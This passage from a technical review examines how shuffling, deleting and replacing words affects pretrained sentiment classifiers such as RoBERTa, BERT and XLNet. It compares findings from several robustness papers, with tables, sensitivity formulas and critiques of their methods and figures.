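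Pham and colleagues then shuffled single words, two-word chunks or three-word chunks, ten times each, leaving the final punctuation mark in place. If the task involved a pair of texts, they shuffled one sentence and left the other text intact. They summarised the effect in a word-order sensitivity score:

s = (100 − p)/(100 − b),

where p is the accuracy after shuffling and b is the accuracy of guessing, here 50. A score of 0 means that no answer changed, and a score of 1 means that accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Full shuffling left 84.04% of the SST-2 answers unchanged, so the score is 15.96/50 = 0.32. Because the formula divides by 50, the score is twice the share of answers that changed: 0.32 means that 16% of them did.

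| Task | What the classifier decides | Accuracy after a full shuffle | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable | 50.7% | 0.99 |
| RTE | whether one text follows from another | 75.7% | 0.49 |
| QQP | whether two questions ask the same thing | 83.2% | 0.34 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences mean the same | 83.9% | 0.32 |
| SST-2 | whether a review is positive or negative | 84.0% | 0.32 |
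| QNLI | whether a passage answers a question | 89.4% | 0.21 |

On CoLA, the classifiers labeled almost every shuffled sentence unacceptable, which counted as an error for the half originally labeled acceptable. The same kinds of network can therefore detect scrambled word order when the task requires it, but training on sentiment labels does little to encourage this.

Shuffling larger chunks of the SST-2 sentences reduced accuracy less. Accuracy was 88.35% with two-word chunks and 90.56% with three-word chunks, with scores of 0.23 and 0.19. Since all three shuffles move words about equally far, the difference probably comes from keeping neighbouring words together. The classifiers seem to use some word order, mostly over short distances. A larger version of RoBERTa was no more sensitive than the others, with 83.71% accuracy after a full shuffle.

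Pham and colleagues also swapped two randomly chosen nouns in each sentence, and 97.78% of the SST-2 answers stayed the same. This is an easy test for sentiment classifiers, because swapping nouns such as "film" and "performances" rarely turns praise into criticism. Swapping two adjectives would be much more likely to change a sentence's sentiment.

### Deciding by one word

If shuffling changes so few answers, the classifier may be relying mainly on a few words with strong sentiment. Pham and colleagues tested this with LIME, a method that repeatedly hides random words and measures how much the classifier's confidence falls when a given word is missing. They applied it to the 523 SST-2 sentences that RoBERTa had labelled correctly in all five shuffles. RoBERTa labelled one of these, "the film's performances are thrilling", positive with a confidence that rounded to 1.00 in every order tested.

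For each sentence, they looked up the most important word according to LIME in a lexicon of positive and negative words. The sentence was positive in all 174 cases where that word was positive, and negative in 119 of the 126 cases (94.4%) where it was negative. They concluded that a single salient word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of the SST-2 sentences.

The 60% is an extrapolation. The lexicon contained only 300 of the 523 words, and the estimate assumes that the missing words would have matched the labels about as often as the others. The researchers confirmed a match in 293 of the 804 sentences they had selected, or 36%. A second lexicon covered 413 of the words but matched the labels less often, giving 367 confirmed cases, or 46%.

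The test is also somewhat circular. LIME picks the word that contributes most to the classifier's answer, and the answer is always correct in these sentences, so one would expect the word's sentiment to usually match the label. Someone without the classifier would first have to work out which word to look at. The experiment is good evidence that RoBERTa's answers often agree with one strong word, but weaker evidence that the task requires only one word.

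### Whether a shuffled review still has a label

*Out of Order* treats indifference to word order as a defect. According to the paper, an ideal reader would reject a shuffled sentence, or guess if rejecting it were not an option. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) took the same view in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* and tested it with people as well as classifiers. They sorted the words of each sentence alphabetically, reversed them, or shuffled them until no two original neighbours remained together. One negative SST-2 sentence became "a by-the-numbers do effort enhance franchise much n't that the to wo", and RoBERTa still labelled it negative with 99.92% confidence.

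Crowd workers judged between 94% and 96% of the texts reordered in these ways to be incomprehensible, compared with about 8% of the originals. RoBERTa kept its original answer for 83.3% of the sorted SST-2 sentences, 82.5% of the reversed ones and 84.8% of the shuffled ones, and its average confidence stayed above 99% for all three. These differences are small, although reversing a sentence moves words 50% farther than a typical shuffle does. Moving words farther seems to matter little once neighbouring words have been separated or reversed.

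Gupta and colleagues argue that none of these texts has a correct label, so a reliable classifier should keep its original answer only half the time and have a confidence near 50%. They also asked crowd workers to classify altered SST-2 sentences by reconstructing them as best they could. The workers got 49% right, compared with 83% for unaltered sentences. But some of the altered sentences had words removed or replaced, so the 49% doesn't measure how well people classify sentences that have only been reordered.

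People can probably do better than chance at judging the sentiment of a scrambled sentence that contains "thrilling". Lu and Datta (2022) say in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* that people and most classifiers would justifiably call "film the good very is" positive. Pham and colleagues mention earlier research in which people understood sentences regardless of word order, especially when one interpretation was much more plausible than the others.

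*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) measures how well GPT-2, a network that predicts the next word of a text, can do so without knowing the order of the preceding words. The paper concludes that the unordered words contain almost as much information as the ordered sequence, and that this is a fact about language as much as about the network. Predicting the next word isn't the same as judging a review, but if a reader can often guess the original order from the words, a classifier may be right to give the same answer when the words are reordered.

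This is a good defence of the unchanged answers but not of the confidence. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, shuffling changed 15.2% of RoBERTa's answers, while its average confidence was 99.17%. Even if its confidence was 100% for every unchanged answer, it must have averaged at least 94% for the changed ones. For about one sentence in seven, the classifier gave opposite answers to the same words in two orders, and its confidence in the second answer was usually far too high, whatever the right label for the shuffled text.

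### How much accuracy depends on order

If only the test sentences are shuffled, some errors could occur because the classifier wasn't trained on shuffled text. Hessel and Schofield (2021), in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, avoided this problem by shuffling the training sentences too, in a new order on each pass through the data. They also removed punctuation and capitalization. The resulting classifiers could learn only from which words a sentence contained.

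| SST-2 test accuracy | Words in order | Words shuffled in training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.6% | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa | 95.8% | 85.5% |

A simpler classifier that ignores word order and uses non-contextual word embeddings reached 80.0% accuracy. Pretrained transformers therefore retain an advantage of about 6 points even without word order. Hessel and Schofield stress how little accuracy falls in most GLUE tasks. The loss looks larger when measured by error rate, which rose from 7.4% to 13.3% for BERT and more than tripled for RoBERTa, from 4.2% to 14.5%. A small part of the increase may come from the missing punctuation.

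Shuffling also changed BERT's internal representations less than one might expect. Hessel and Schofield took BERT before fine-tuning and compared the numbers it computes for each word in a normal sentence and in a shuffled one. They could match the same words far more accurately than chance. Attention patterns stayed similar too. The representations and attention patterns both depended more on word order in the later layers.

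Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on shuffled sentences and tested it on normal ones. It got 91.97% right on SST-2, about two points below the 94.04% of a classifier trained normally. That is well above the 85.5% that Hessel and Schofield measured when they shuffled both the training and test sentences. The two experiments used different test sentences and prepared the text differently, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that RoBERTa learns something about word order in pretraining and can use it on normal text even after sentiment training on shuffled sentences.

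Older networks without this kind of pretraining also do only slightly worse on reordered text. In *On the Effect of Word Order on Cross-lingual Sentiment Analysis*, Atrio, Badia and Barnes (2019) randomly reordered the words in sentences from Spanish and Catalan hotel reviews. They measured macro F1, a score for how completely and accurately the classifier finds each label, averaged over the labels. Reordering lowered macro F1 by an average of 1.6 points for a BiLSTM and 3.0 for a CNN. But each test set had only a few hundred sentences, and results varied by up to about 4 points between training runs of the same network, so neither figure is precise.

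In that experiment, swapping two words was also enough to reverse a prediction. The researchers trained a BiLSTM on English reviews and used embeddings shared between languages to apply it to Spanish ones. It classified "hotel perfecto" as negative but "perfecto hotel", which puts the adjective first as in English, as positive.

### When the answer should change

A classifier should change its answer when reordering changes the correct label, as it does between "The acting is good, not bad" and "The acting is bad, not good". A classifier that ignores word order would give both sentences the same label, so it would score 50% on a test made up entirely of such pairs. Its accuracy on SST-2 could still be high, because few film-review sentences depend on this kind of contrast.

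Hessel and Schofield show the damage more directly with GLUE's diagnostic set of inference questions, which are sorted by the linguistic skill they require. On double negation, as in "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", the correlation between BERT's answers and the correct ones was 31.7, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The correlation was −4.3 for the version trained and tested on shuffled words.

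Lu and Datta developed a way to measure how much a classifier depends on the position of each word. It builds on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. They treat a sentence of n words as a team of 2n members, with each word contributing its presence and its position separately. The credit for member i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (2n − |S| − 1)!/(2n)!] · [f(S and i) − f(S)],

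where the sum covers every group S of the other members, and f(S) is the classifier's average output when only the members of S are kept. The second bracket is the difference that adding i makes, and the first weights each group so that the result is an average over all the orders in which the team could assemble. To remove a word's presence, the method puts a substitute in its place. To remove its position, the method lets the word land in any place that isn't fixed. If only the positions of the first two words in "a b c d" are kept, for example, it averages over "a b c d" and "a b d c".

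Lu and Datta measured how much word positions contributed to the predictions of four classifiers trained on SST-2: BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), RoBERTa and StructBERT, whose pretraining includes putting words back in order. The test sentences followed a template such as "The movie is not good", and all four classifiers labelled at least 99% of them correctly. The positions of the two words in "not bad" contributed substantially to every classifier's predictions, but the positions in "not good" contributed almost nothing for BERT and DistilBERT. Lu and Datta think this is because "not" has come to count as a negative word in its own right. Its presence would then be enough to offset "good", so the classifier wouldn't have to learn that "not" must come before the adjective.

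To exploit this weakness, they added phrases such as "not gonna lie" and "never as expected" to sentences without a negation. For example, "The movie is good" became "The movie is good not gonna lie". The phrases were meant to be neutral, so the label should stay the same. The table gives the accuracy on positive sentences.

| Where the phrase stands | DistilBERT | BERT | RoBERTa | StructBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
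| At the end | 85% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| At the end, after a comma | 96% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| At the beginning | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On negative sentences with the phrase at the end and no comma, BERT scored 91% and DistilBERT 96%.

The first and last rows contain the same words in two orders, so comparing them tests reordering, even though adding the phrase was itself an insertion. BERT lost 15 points when the phrase moved from the beginning to the end. If BERT treated "not" as equally negative in every position, the move would have made no difference. BERT seems to respond to "not" being next to "good" without fully accounting for which of them comes first, so here it is oversensitive. However, "The movie is good not as expected" is hard to interpret without a comma, and some readers might not call it clearly positive, which weakens the test.

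### Extra training on word order

Because CoLA classifiers are so sensitive to word order, Pham and colleagues tried training RoBERTa on a similar task before fine-tuning it on each target task. They copied the target task's sentences, swapped two random words in each copy, and trained the network to distinguish the originals from the altered copies. It reached about 95% accuracy on new sentences. They then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it on the target task as usual.

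For SST-2, accuracy after a full shuffle fell from 84.26% to 76.97%, which raised the sensitivity score from 0.31 to 0.46. Average accuracy on normal sentences over five training runs also fell slightly, from 94.50% to 94.22%. SST-2 was the only task tested that didn't gain on average, while RTE gained the most, about one point. This fits the idea that ordinary film-review sentences rarely require close attention to word order.

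*Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) calls the approach unreliable because accuracy on shuffled text remains well above chance. This objection holds only if a shuffled review ought to be unclassifiable. A better test for sentiment would be whether the extra training helps classifiers distinguish pairs such as "good, not bad" and "bad, not good", which random shuffling seldom produces.

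### The worst order instead of an average one

Random shuffles show how a classifier responds to a typical new order, but an attacker needs only one order that changes the answer. In *Out of Order*, RoBERTa kept 84% of its correct SST-2 answers after a single full shuffle, but only 65% (523 of 804 sentences) through all five shuffles. An attacker who tried five random orders would therefore have succeeded against 35% of the sentences, compared with 16% for a single try.

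If every sentence had been equally easy to flip, only 0.84⁵, or about 42%, would have survived all five shuffles. The actual figure is much higher because some sentences almost never flip while others flip often. Each additional random shuffle would therefore flip fewer new sentences, though a search guided by the classifier's scores might still find word orders that random shuffling misses.

Neither Pham and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues ran such a search, and the reordering attack that Zhang and colleagues define also picks its new order at random. A simple search would try every swap of two words. An 18-word sentence has 153 such swaps, 17 of them between neighbouring words, so trying them all would take fewer queries than the 166 that TextFooler needed for an average MR sentence.

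The harder part would be making sure that reordering doesn't change the correct label. A search for the order that most reduces the positive score of "The acting is good, not bad" might well produce "The acting is bad, not good", and the classifier would be correct to change its label. The similarity filters used in synonym attacks would probably miss this, since a sentence encoder that mainly measures shared words would rate the two versions as nearly identical. An attacker could restrict the search to moving whole clauses, as in "Not bad, the acting is good", or have people check the results. Without such a safeguard, a bag-of-words model would appear perfectly robust because it ignores word order.

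## Deleting words

"Word deletion" refers to four procedures that remove different words. In three of them, testers look for a change in the classifier's answer, but in the fourth they find that the answer stays the same. A deletion score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which procedure produced it.

| Words deleted | How the tester picks them | What the tester looks for |
|---|---|---|
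| Random words | without consulting the classifier | how often the answer changes |
| The most salient words | by how much the classifier's score falls without each one | how few deletions change the answer |
| Particular parts of speech | for example, only nouns or only verbs | how often the answer changes |
| The least salient words | by how little the score falls without each one | how short the text gets before the answer changes |

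The simplest method is to delete words at random. When Zhao and Ma deleted a third of the words in SST-5 sentences, XLNet's accuracy fell from 55.2% to 41.9%. Deleting the most salient words is a searched attack that ranks the words as TextFooler does, but removes the top ones instead of replacing them. In "the film's performances are thrilling", it would probably delete "thrilling" first. If the classifier's prediction then changed, that would hardly be an error, because the remaining words express no opinion.

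### Input reduction

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) introduced input reduction, which deletes the least salient words. They were examining the common practice of explaining a network's answer by highlighting the words whose removal lowers its confidence most. If the answer depends on those words, deleting the others should leave a short text from which a person could reach the same answer.

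Feng and colleagues measured a word's importance by how far the network's confidence falls when the word is deleted, much as Jin and colleagues later did for TextFooler. But Feng's group tracked confidence in the network's original answer, whether or not it was correct. Their procedure computes every word's importance, deletes the least important word, and repeats this on the shorter text. It stops when the next deletion would change the answer. To save time, they estimated all the importance values at once from the network's gradients.

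The table follows the procedure on "The acting is good, not bad", with invented probabilities.

| Text | Probability of "positive" | Word deleted next |
|---|---|---|
| The acting is good, not bad | 0.96 | bad |
| The acting is good, not | 0.97 | not |
| The acting is good | 0.98 | The |
| acting is good | 0.98 | good |
| acting is | 0.93 | is |
| acting | 0.91 | – |

In the first step, deleting "bad" raises the probability from 0.96 to 0.97, so its importance is −0.01, the lowest of the six. In the fourth, deleting "good" lowers the probability by 0.05, while deleting "is" or "acting" would lower it by more, say 0.06 and 0.08. A classifier might behave like this if "acting" appeared mostly in favourable training reviews. The deletion reduces "acting is good", which is plainly positive, to "acting is", which expresses no opinion, but the classifier still classifies it as positive with 93%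 confidence. Feng and colleagues set out to expose this undersensitivity.

Their detailed results come from three other tasks: answering questions about a passage (the SQuAD dataset), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and answering questions about a picture. They widened the search to consider up to five of the least important words at each step. The average text shrank to between 1.5 and 2.3 words, depending on the task, with no change in the answer. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the network's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

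Crowd workers couldn't do the same. On 200 examples per task, their score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on the passage questions and from 76.1% to 40.6% on the picture questions. On SNLI, it fell from 76.4% to 27.7% when the second sentence followed from the first, but only from 76.2% to 60.6% when the second contradicted the first.

Feng and colleagues report "similar results" for IMDB reviews but give no figures. They concentrated on tasks with two inputs because a one-word question is obviously too short to answer. But if a review shrinks to "thrilling", the classifier is right to call it positive, so a shortened review shows undersensitivity only when a reader could not label it.

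They think the cause is overconfidence, because ordinary training never teaches a network to be unsure about texts with no right answer. But the leftover words aren't arbitrary. When they gave 150 reduced SNLI texts to a network of a different design, it made the same prediction as the first network for 81.3% of them, so both had probably learned the same patterns from the dataset. If "acting" is more common in positive reviews, "positive" is a sensible guess for that word alone, but 91% confidence is too high.

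Further training reduced the problem when it added a reward for spreading probability evenly over the labels on reduced texts. On SQuAD, the average number of words left after reduction grew from 2.3 to 5.0, and accuracy on normal texts hardly changed. Training on randomly shortened texts instead did not help.

### Opposite meanings of success

Feng and colleagues count a reduction as successful if the answer survives. *TextAttack* (2020), which describes a software toolkit for attacking text classifiers, defines the goal in the same way: as few words as possible with the same predicted label. In the TextAttack code, a text that loses its label scores 0. Any other text scores

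(n₀ − n)/n₀ + p/n₀,

up to a maximum of 1, where n₀ is the original number of words, n the current number and p the probability of the label. Reducing the six-word review to "acting" would score 5/6 + 0.91/6, or about 0.985. The ready-made TextAttack attack also protects stop words, so "The" and "is" would stay. A comment in its code describes the goal as "untargeted classification", which is the toolkit's name for lowering the correct label's score, but the instruction that follows sets the goal to input reduction.

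Zhang and colleagues use input reduction as a deletion attack, which they count as successful when the classifier's answer changes. They collected 1,000 successful examples for each dataset and classifier, and the undefended classifier got every one wrong. In Feng and colleagues' original experiments, a network's accuracy on the reduced texts equals its accuracy on the full ones, because the procedure never accepts a deletion that changes the answer. One way to turn the method into an attack is to delete one more word than Feng and colleagues would, so that the answer changes.

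A high success rate for "input reduction" can therefore mean that a classifier is undersensitive or that it is oversensitive, depending on the paper. The shortened texts differ between papers too. Zhang and colleagues required theirs to stay close to the original according to a sentence encoder, and the average similarity on IMDB was 0.94, so these texts can't be single words. When they asked a March 2023 version of ChatGPT whether each successful example was similar in meaning to its original, it said yes for 73% of the IMDB examples and 78% of the Amazon ones. The question was about meaning, not sentiment, so some of the rejected texts may still have had a clear label.

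### Nouns, verbs and adjectives

Samadi and Sullivan (2024), in *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*, tested which parts of speech a CNN depends on. They first made 100 copies of each of 990 IMDB reviews and deleted ten random words from each copy. This misled the CNN on 12,873 of the 99,000 copies (13%). In the copies that misled it, the deleted words included at least one noun 81.7% of the time and at least one verb 77.5% of the time. Samadi and Sullivan took this as evidence that the CNN was most vulnerable to losing nouns and verbs.

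Those percentages are weak evidence, because nouns and verbs are common. If one word in five is a noun, a random set of ten words will include at least one noun 89% of the time, whether the deletion succeeds or fails. Only a comparison with the failed deletions could show whether losing nouns is especially harmful.

The researchers then built an attack that searched for nouns, verbs and adjectives whose removal would mislead the CNN. They made 100 versions of each of 100 reviews, removing a different random selection of these words each time. A second network, trained on earlier successes and failures, predicted which of the 10,000 versions would mislead the CNN. They gave the CNN only the 100 versions with the highest predictions. The table shows the CNN's accuracy when the attack could remove all three parts of speech, which was the most effective combination overall.

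| Share removed | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| 1% | 54% | 85% | 81% |
| 5% | 73% | 70% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 58% | 18% |
| 15% | 61% | 43% | 15% |

The attack masks words rather than deleting them. It replaces each masked word with a placeholder, so the remaining words keep their positions. The starting accuracy on IMDB is also unusually high compared with the 89.2% of the CNN that Jin and colleagues attacked.

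Strangely, removing 1% of the words reduced accuracy on IMDB more than removing 5%, 10% or 15%. Samadi and Sullivan conclude that which words are removed matters more than how many. That is surely true, but it doesn't explain why removing more words would do less harm. A review missing eleven words is more likely to have lost a crucial one than a review missing two or three. The explanation should also apply to Amazon and Yelp reviews, yet accuracy there fell steadily as more words were removed.

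A better explanation is that the accuracy depends on how well the second network selects versions. If the CNN misclassified 13% of the 10,000 versions, as in the random experiment, a perfect selector could fill all 100 places from those 1,300 and reduce accuracy to 0%. An accuracy of 54% means that the CNN misclassified 46 of the selected versions, and 73% means that it misclassified 27. The second network may have selected better at 1% than at 5%, and the CNN may have been equally sensitive at both.

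Chance could also have played a large part in the 19-point gap, because the top 100 texts can include many versions of the same review, and a few borderline reviews could then decide the result. If the 100 texts in each test were independent, a gap that large would be almost three times its standard error, which rarely happens by luck. The other combinations also gave erratic results. Removing only nouns became less effective as the percentage rose, and accuracy dipped sharply at 10% for verbs alone and at 5% for adjectives alone.

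The size of the change budget is also uncertain. Samadi and Sullivan define the percentage once as a share of the whole review and elsewhere as a share of its nouns, verbs and adjectives. In their printed example, a 1% deletion removed four nouns from a text of about 115 words, which fits neither definition. The IMDB figures show that removing a few words can cause this CNN to misclassify reviews, but they don't support the claim that light deletion causes more errors than heavy deletion. It would have been fairer to compare the share of all 10,000 versions that caused a misclassification at each percentage.

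### Requiring that confidence not rise

A search can find cases of undersensitivity but can't prove that there are none, unless it tries every possible deletion. An 18-word sentence has 262,142 shortened versions, and a 215-word review has about 5 × 10⁶⁴. Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness Under Text Deletion Interventions*, therefore looked for a way to prove that a network behaves acceptably under all of them. They require that

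P(ŷ | x′) ≤ P(ŷ | x)

for every text x′ that one can make by deleting words from x, where ŷ is the network's answer to the full text. The network may keep its answer after a deletion, but it must not become more confident in it.

They tested this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They deleted words only from the premise. For a fifth of the SNLI test examples, a search could remove at least 78% of the premise without lowering the network's confidence.

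Welbl and colleagues' proof method, interval bound propagation, calculates a range containing every value that each number inside the network could take under any deletion. An example passes if the top of the range for the original answer's probability is no higher than that probability on the full text. The ranges are often wider than necessary, so the method can fail to prove something true, but it never proves anything false. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) describes existing interval methods as unable to handle deletions, because deletions change the length of the text. Welbl and colleagues handled them for one small attention network by first calculating how deletions change its attention weights. The network later adds up the words of each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers.

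They measured ordinary accuracy and two stricter scores. The first is the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly and for which a search finds no deletion that raises its confidence. The second, verified accuracy, is the share that it classifies correctly and for which they can prove that no such deletion exists. The table gives the SNLI results for four kinds of training.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct, no violation found | Correct and proven |
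|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.2% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| Rewarding less confident answers | 77.3% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Penalising violations found by a search | 76.1% | 23.8% | 5.5% |
| Penalising violations of the interval bounds | 75.5% | 19.3% | 18.4% |

Almost none of the standard network's correct answers met the requirement. On premises short enough to check exhaustively (up to 12 tokens), 5.1% of the examples passed and the proof method could verify 4.3%, so the low score is due more to the network's behaviour than to weak proofs. Weak proofs matter more for the network trained on violations found by a search, where 31.9% of the short examples passed the exhaustive check but the method could verify only 5.1%. Training with interval bounds raised verified accuracy the most, but it lowered ordinary accuracy from 60.0% to 45.0% on a second, more varied dataset.

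The requirement suits natural language inference better than sentiment classification. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that deleting a qualifier such as "somewhat" can justify more confidence. They consider such cases very rare in their datasets, but they are common in reviews. Deleting "somewhat" from "somewhat good", or the complaint from a mostly favourable review, should make a classifier more confident that the review is positive. The requirement also gives the wrong results for the invented example above. It would forbid the reasonable rise from 0.96 to 0.98 when the review becomes "The acting is good", but allow an unreasonable confidence of 0.91 when only "acting" is left.

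### Missing evidence and model error

If deleting words changes a classifier's answer, the new answer is a mistake only if the remaining words still show the original sentiment. If they don't, no reader could recover the label, and the best a two-class classifier can do is give each label a probability near 50%.

Short sentences can easily lose all their evidence. Suppose that the sentiment of every SST-5 sentence depends on one word, and that XLNet has its usual accuracy when the word survives and guesses among the five labels when it doesn't. After random deletion of a third of the words, its accuracy would be

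2/3 × 55.2% + 1/3 × 20% = 43.5%.

Zhao and Ma measured an accuracy of 41.9%, so missing evidence alone could account for most of the loss. Many real sentences contain more than one useful word, and XLNet may have made avoidable mistakes on those, but the score doesn't show how much of the loss came from each cause.

Long reviews are usually repetitive. If an IMDB review contains five words that each reveal the verdict, deleting a third of its words at random removes all five only about once in 243 times, and with ten such words, about once in 59,000. A classifier should therefore withstand heavy random deletion on most long reviews, unless praise and criticism are so evenly balanced that a few words decide the verdict.

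By this standard, the 13% of ten-word deletions that misled Samadi and Sullivan's CNN look mostly like model error, because ten words are only about 5% of a typical IMDB review. However, with 100 copies of each review, as few as 129 of the 990 reviews could have produced all the failures. Their printed example is a clearer case of model error. In a negative review of a documentary about Goebbels, the writer complains that the film "crawls along", that much of its material isn't very interesting, and that he or she "found it wanting". Deleting a single adjective or a single verb changed the CNN's classification, although no single deletion could remove all of those complaints.

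Review length alone doesn't determine how well a classifier handles deleted words. With 15% of the words removed, the CNN kept more of its accuracy on IMDB than on the other two datasets, as one would expect if long reviews contain more evidence of sentiment than the classifier needs. But it kept far less on Yelp than on Amazon, even though Amazon reviews are usually shorter.

In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2025) built a defence that classifies many randomly shortened copies of a text. A fixed deletion rate worked poorly when texts varied in length, so they adjusted the rate to each text. They report the clearest gains over earlier methods on longer texts.

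Searched deletion targets the words that express the sentiment, so people have to read what is left. Xu and colleagues' "cannot tell" option would suit this well. Accuracy would then be measured only on the texts that people can still label. For the others, the useful measure would be the classifier's confidence, which should be close to 50% on a text like "the film's performances are".

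## The three kinds of change tested side by side

Two experiments applied all three changes to pretrained transformers, with different results on which change reduces accuracy most. Zhao and Ma altered film-review sentences and found that XLNet coped well when words were replaced with similar ones but badly when they were shuffled or deleted. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, found nearly the reverse for BERT, which lost the most accuracy to synonyms and the least to reordering. The results differ partly because the researchers changed different amounts of each sentence, and partly because some figures in the 2021 paper are hard to reconcile with other experiments.

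### Changing a third of the words

Zhao and Ma trained XLNet on unaltered SST-5 sentences and tested it on eight altered versions of the test set. They chose SST-5 because its short sentences are easier to disrupt. They tested XLNet rather than RoBERTa because they thought RoBERTa's longer training on more data had already made it more robust. Each replacement, insertion or deletion affected a third of the words, about six in an average sentence. They repeated every random change ten times and averaged the results.

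| Change to the test sentences | XLNet's accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.20% | – |
| Replacing words with their nearest neighbours by embedding | 52.01% | 3.19 |
| Replacing words with others of similar sentiment | 51.11% | 4.09 |
| Inserting random words | 47.69% | 7.51 |
| Deleting words | 41.89% | 13.31 |
| Shuffling the whole sentence | 41.69% | 13.51 |
| Reversing the whole sentence | 41.67% | 13.53 |
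| Replacing words with random ones | 37.94% | 17.26 |
| Joining all the words into one string | 36.56% | 18.64 |

The accuracies for deletion, shuffling and reversal are within 0.22 points of one another. On 2,210 test sentences, an accuracy of 42% has a standard error of about one point, so these differences are too small to rank the three.

The damage from replacing words depends mostly on which words are put in. XLNet lost more than five times as many points with random words as with nearest neighbours, although both were put into the same number of randomly chosen places. Most of the loss with random words probably comes from removing the original words, since deleting a third of them already lowered the score by 13.31 points and putting random words in their place lowered it by only about 4 more.

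Neither of the two mild replacements is strictly synonym substitution. In one, Zhao and Ma replaced words with their nearest neighbours in GloVe, a widely used set of ordinary word embeddings, so "good" could become "bad". The other used SentiWordNet, a version of WordNet with sentiment scores, and words with similar scores can differ in meaning. XLNet still lost only 3 to 4 points. Some of that loss may not reflect errors, because a sentence whose "good" has become "bad" should have a new label. XLNet might therefore have lost less than 3 points if Zhao and Ma had used proper synonyms in the same places.

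However, the places were random, so many of the six words in a typical sentence would have been words like "the" and "film", which rarely decide the label. The small loss is evidence about average sensitivity, and it is compatible with the much larger losses that TextFooler causes by targeting salient words.

### Making one change per text

Moradi and Samwald wanted to imitate the noise in everyday text. They fine-tuned the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, along with ELMo, an older pretrained network that builds words from their characters and processes them with LSTMs. They tested all four on five language tasks with seven changes to characters and seven to words. The main results allow one change per text. These are the sentiment accuracies for the three changes of interest here:

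| Classifier | Unaltered | Synonyms | Deletion | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.2% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 76.4% |
| RoBERTa | 94.0% | 74.2% | 74.5% | 77.5% |
| XLNet | 93.1% | 74.1% | 74.7% | 83.8% |
| ELMo | 87.6% | 73.1% | 72.0% | 65.9% |

Only BERT shows a wide gap between the losses from synonyms and from deletion. For RoBERTa and XLNet, the two losses differ by less than a point. ELMo's order is the reverse of BERT's, with losses of 21.7 points from reordering, 15.6 from deletion and 14.5 from synonyms.

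The results for synonyms and deletion each come from 200 texts, so each has a standard error of about 3 points. BERT's 6.2-point gap between the two is less than one and a half times the gap's standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The 8.9-point gap between synonyms and reordering is more reliable, because Moradi and Samwald did not limit reordering to 200 texts. For BERT, the experiment supports the conclusion that one reordering did less harm than one synonym change.

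### Why the rankings differ

| | Zhao and Ma | Moradi and Samwald |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for substitution and deletion | a third of the words | one change per text |
| Reordering | the whole sentence | a run of consecutive words |
| Source of replacements | GloVe neighbours, or SentiWordNet groups | WordNet synonyms |
| Human check of the changed texts | none | for synonyms and deletion, but not for reordering |
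| Labels | five | described as five, but with scores typical of two |

The results for reordering are the easiest to explain. Moradi and Samwald's program rearranges only a short run of consecutive words. In their example, it moves four words to turn "the most common eye color" into "the common most color eye". This leaves most neighbouring words together, while a full shuffle separates nearly all of them. XLNet's accuracy fell by 10% of its starting value in their experiment and by 24% in Zhao and Ma's. The choice of classifier can't explain the difference, since XLNet handled reordering better than any other network that Moradi and Samwald tested.

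Three annotators read the texts with synonyms or deletions, corrected the label where the change required a new one, and discarded texts that no longer made sense or fitted no label. They continued until they had 200 usable texts for each change. Discarding such texts should raise a classifier's accuracy, so without this human check, synonyms and deletion would probably have looked even more damaging compared with reordering in the 2021 ranking.

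The annotators discarded more film-review sentences after deletions than after synonym substitutions, which gives a rough measure of how often each change destroys a sentiment label. To get 200 usable texts, they had to read 221 with one synonym change and 238 with one deletion, so they discarded 10% and 16% respectively. With up to four changes per text, they had to read 290 and 452, and the discarded shares rose to 31% and 56%.

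The remaining possible explanation is the source of the replacements. Besides synonyms in the wrong sense, WordNet supplies rare words and abbreviations. In one of Moradi and Samwald's examples from another task, a question about the diameter of a golf ball became "What is the diam of a golf game ball?", and RoBERTa misclassified it. GloVe's embedding neighbours may be more ordinary words that appear more often in the classifier's training data. This could explain why one WordNet change does more harm than one GloVe replacement. It seems less likely to explain why XLNet lost 19.0 points after one WordNet change but only 3.2 after about six GloVe replacements.

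### Problems with the 2021 figures

Moradi and Samwald report sentiment accuracies of 92.2%, 93.1% and 94.0%, which do not fit the dataset they describe. Its five labels and 2,210 test sentences match SST-5, on which Zhao and Ma's BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa scored only 52% to 57%. Larger networks would not close this gap of nearly 40 points. The reported accuracies are close to what Hessel and Schofield measured on SST-2, but neither the description of the data nor the list of training settings resolves the contradiction.

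The number of labels affects how to interpret the losses. With two labels, BERT's fall from 92.2% to 67.5% takes it more than halfway to the 50% expected from random guessing. With five, a weaker synonym could have changed the correct label, so some predictions counted as errors might be right, although the annotators were supposed to correct such labels.

Five of the eight sentiment figures for synonyms and deletion, such as 73.7%, also don't fit a test on 200 texts, where accuracy must be a multiple of 0.5%. Averaging over several training runs can't be the reason, because Moradi and Samwald report only the first run.

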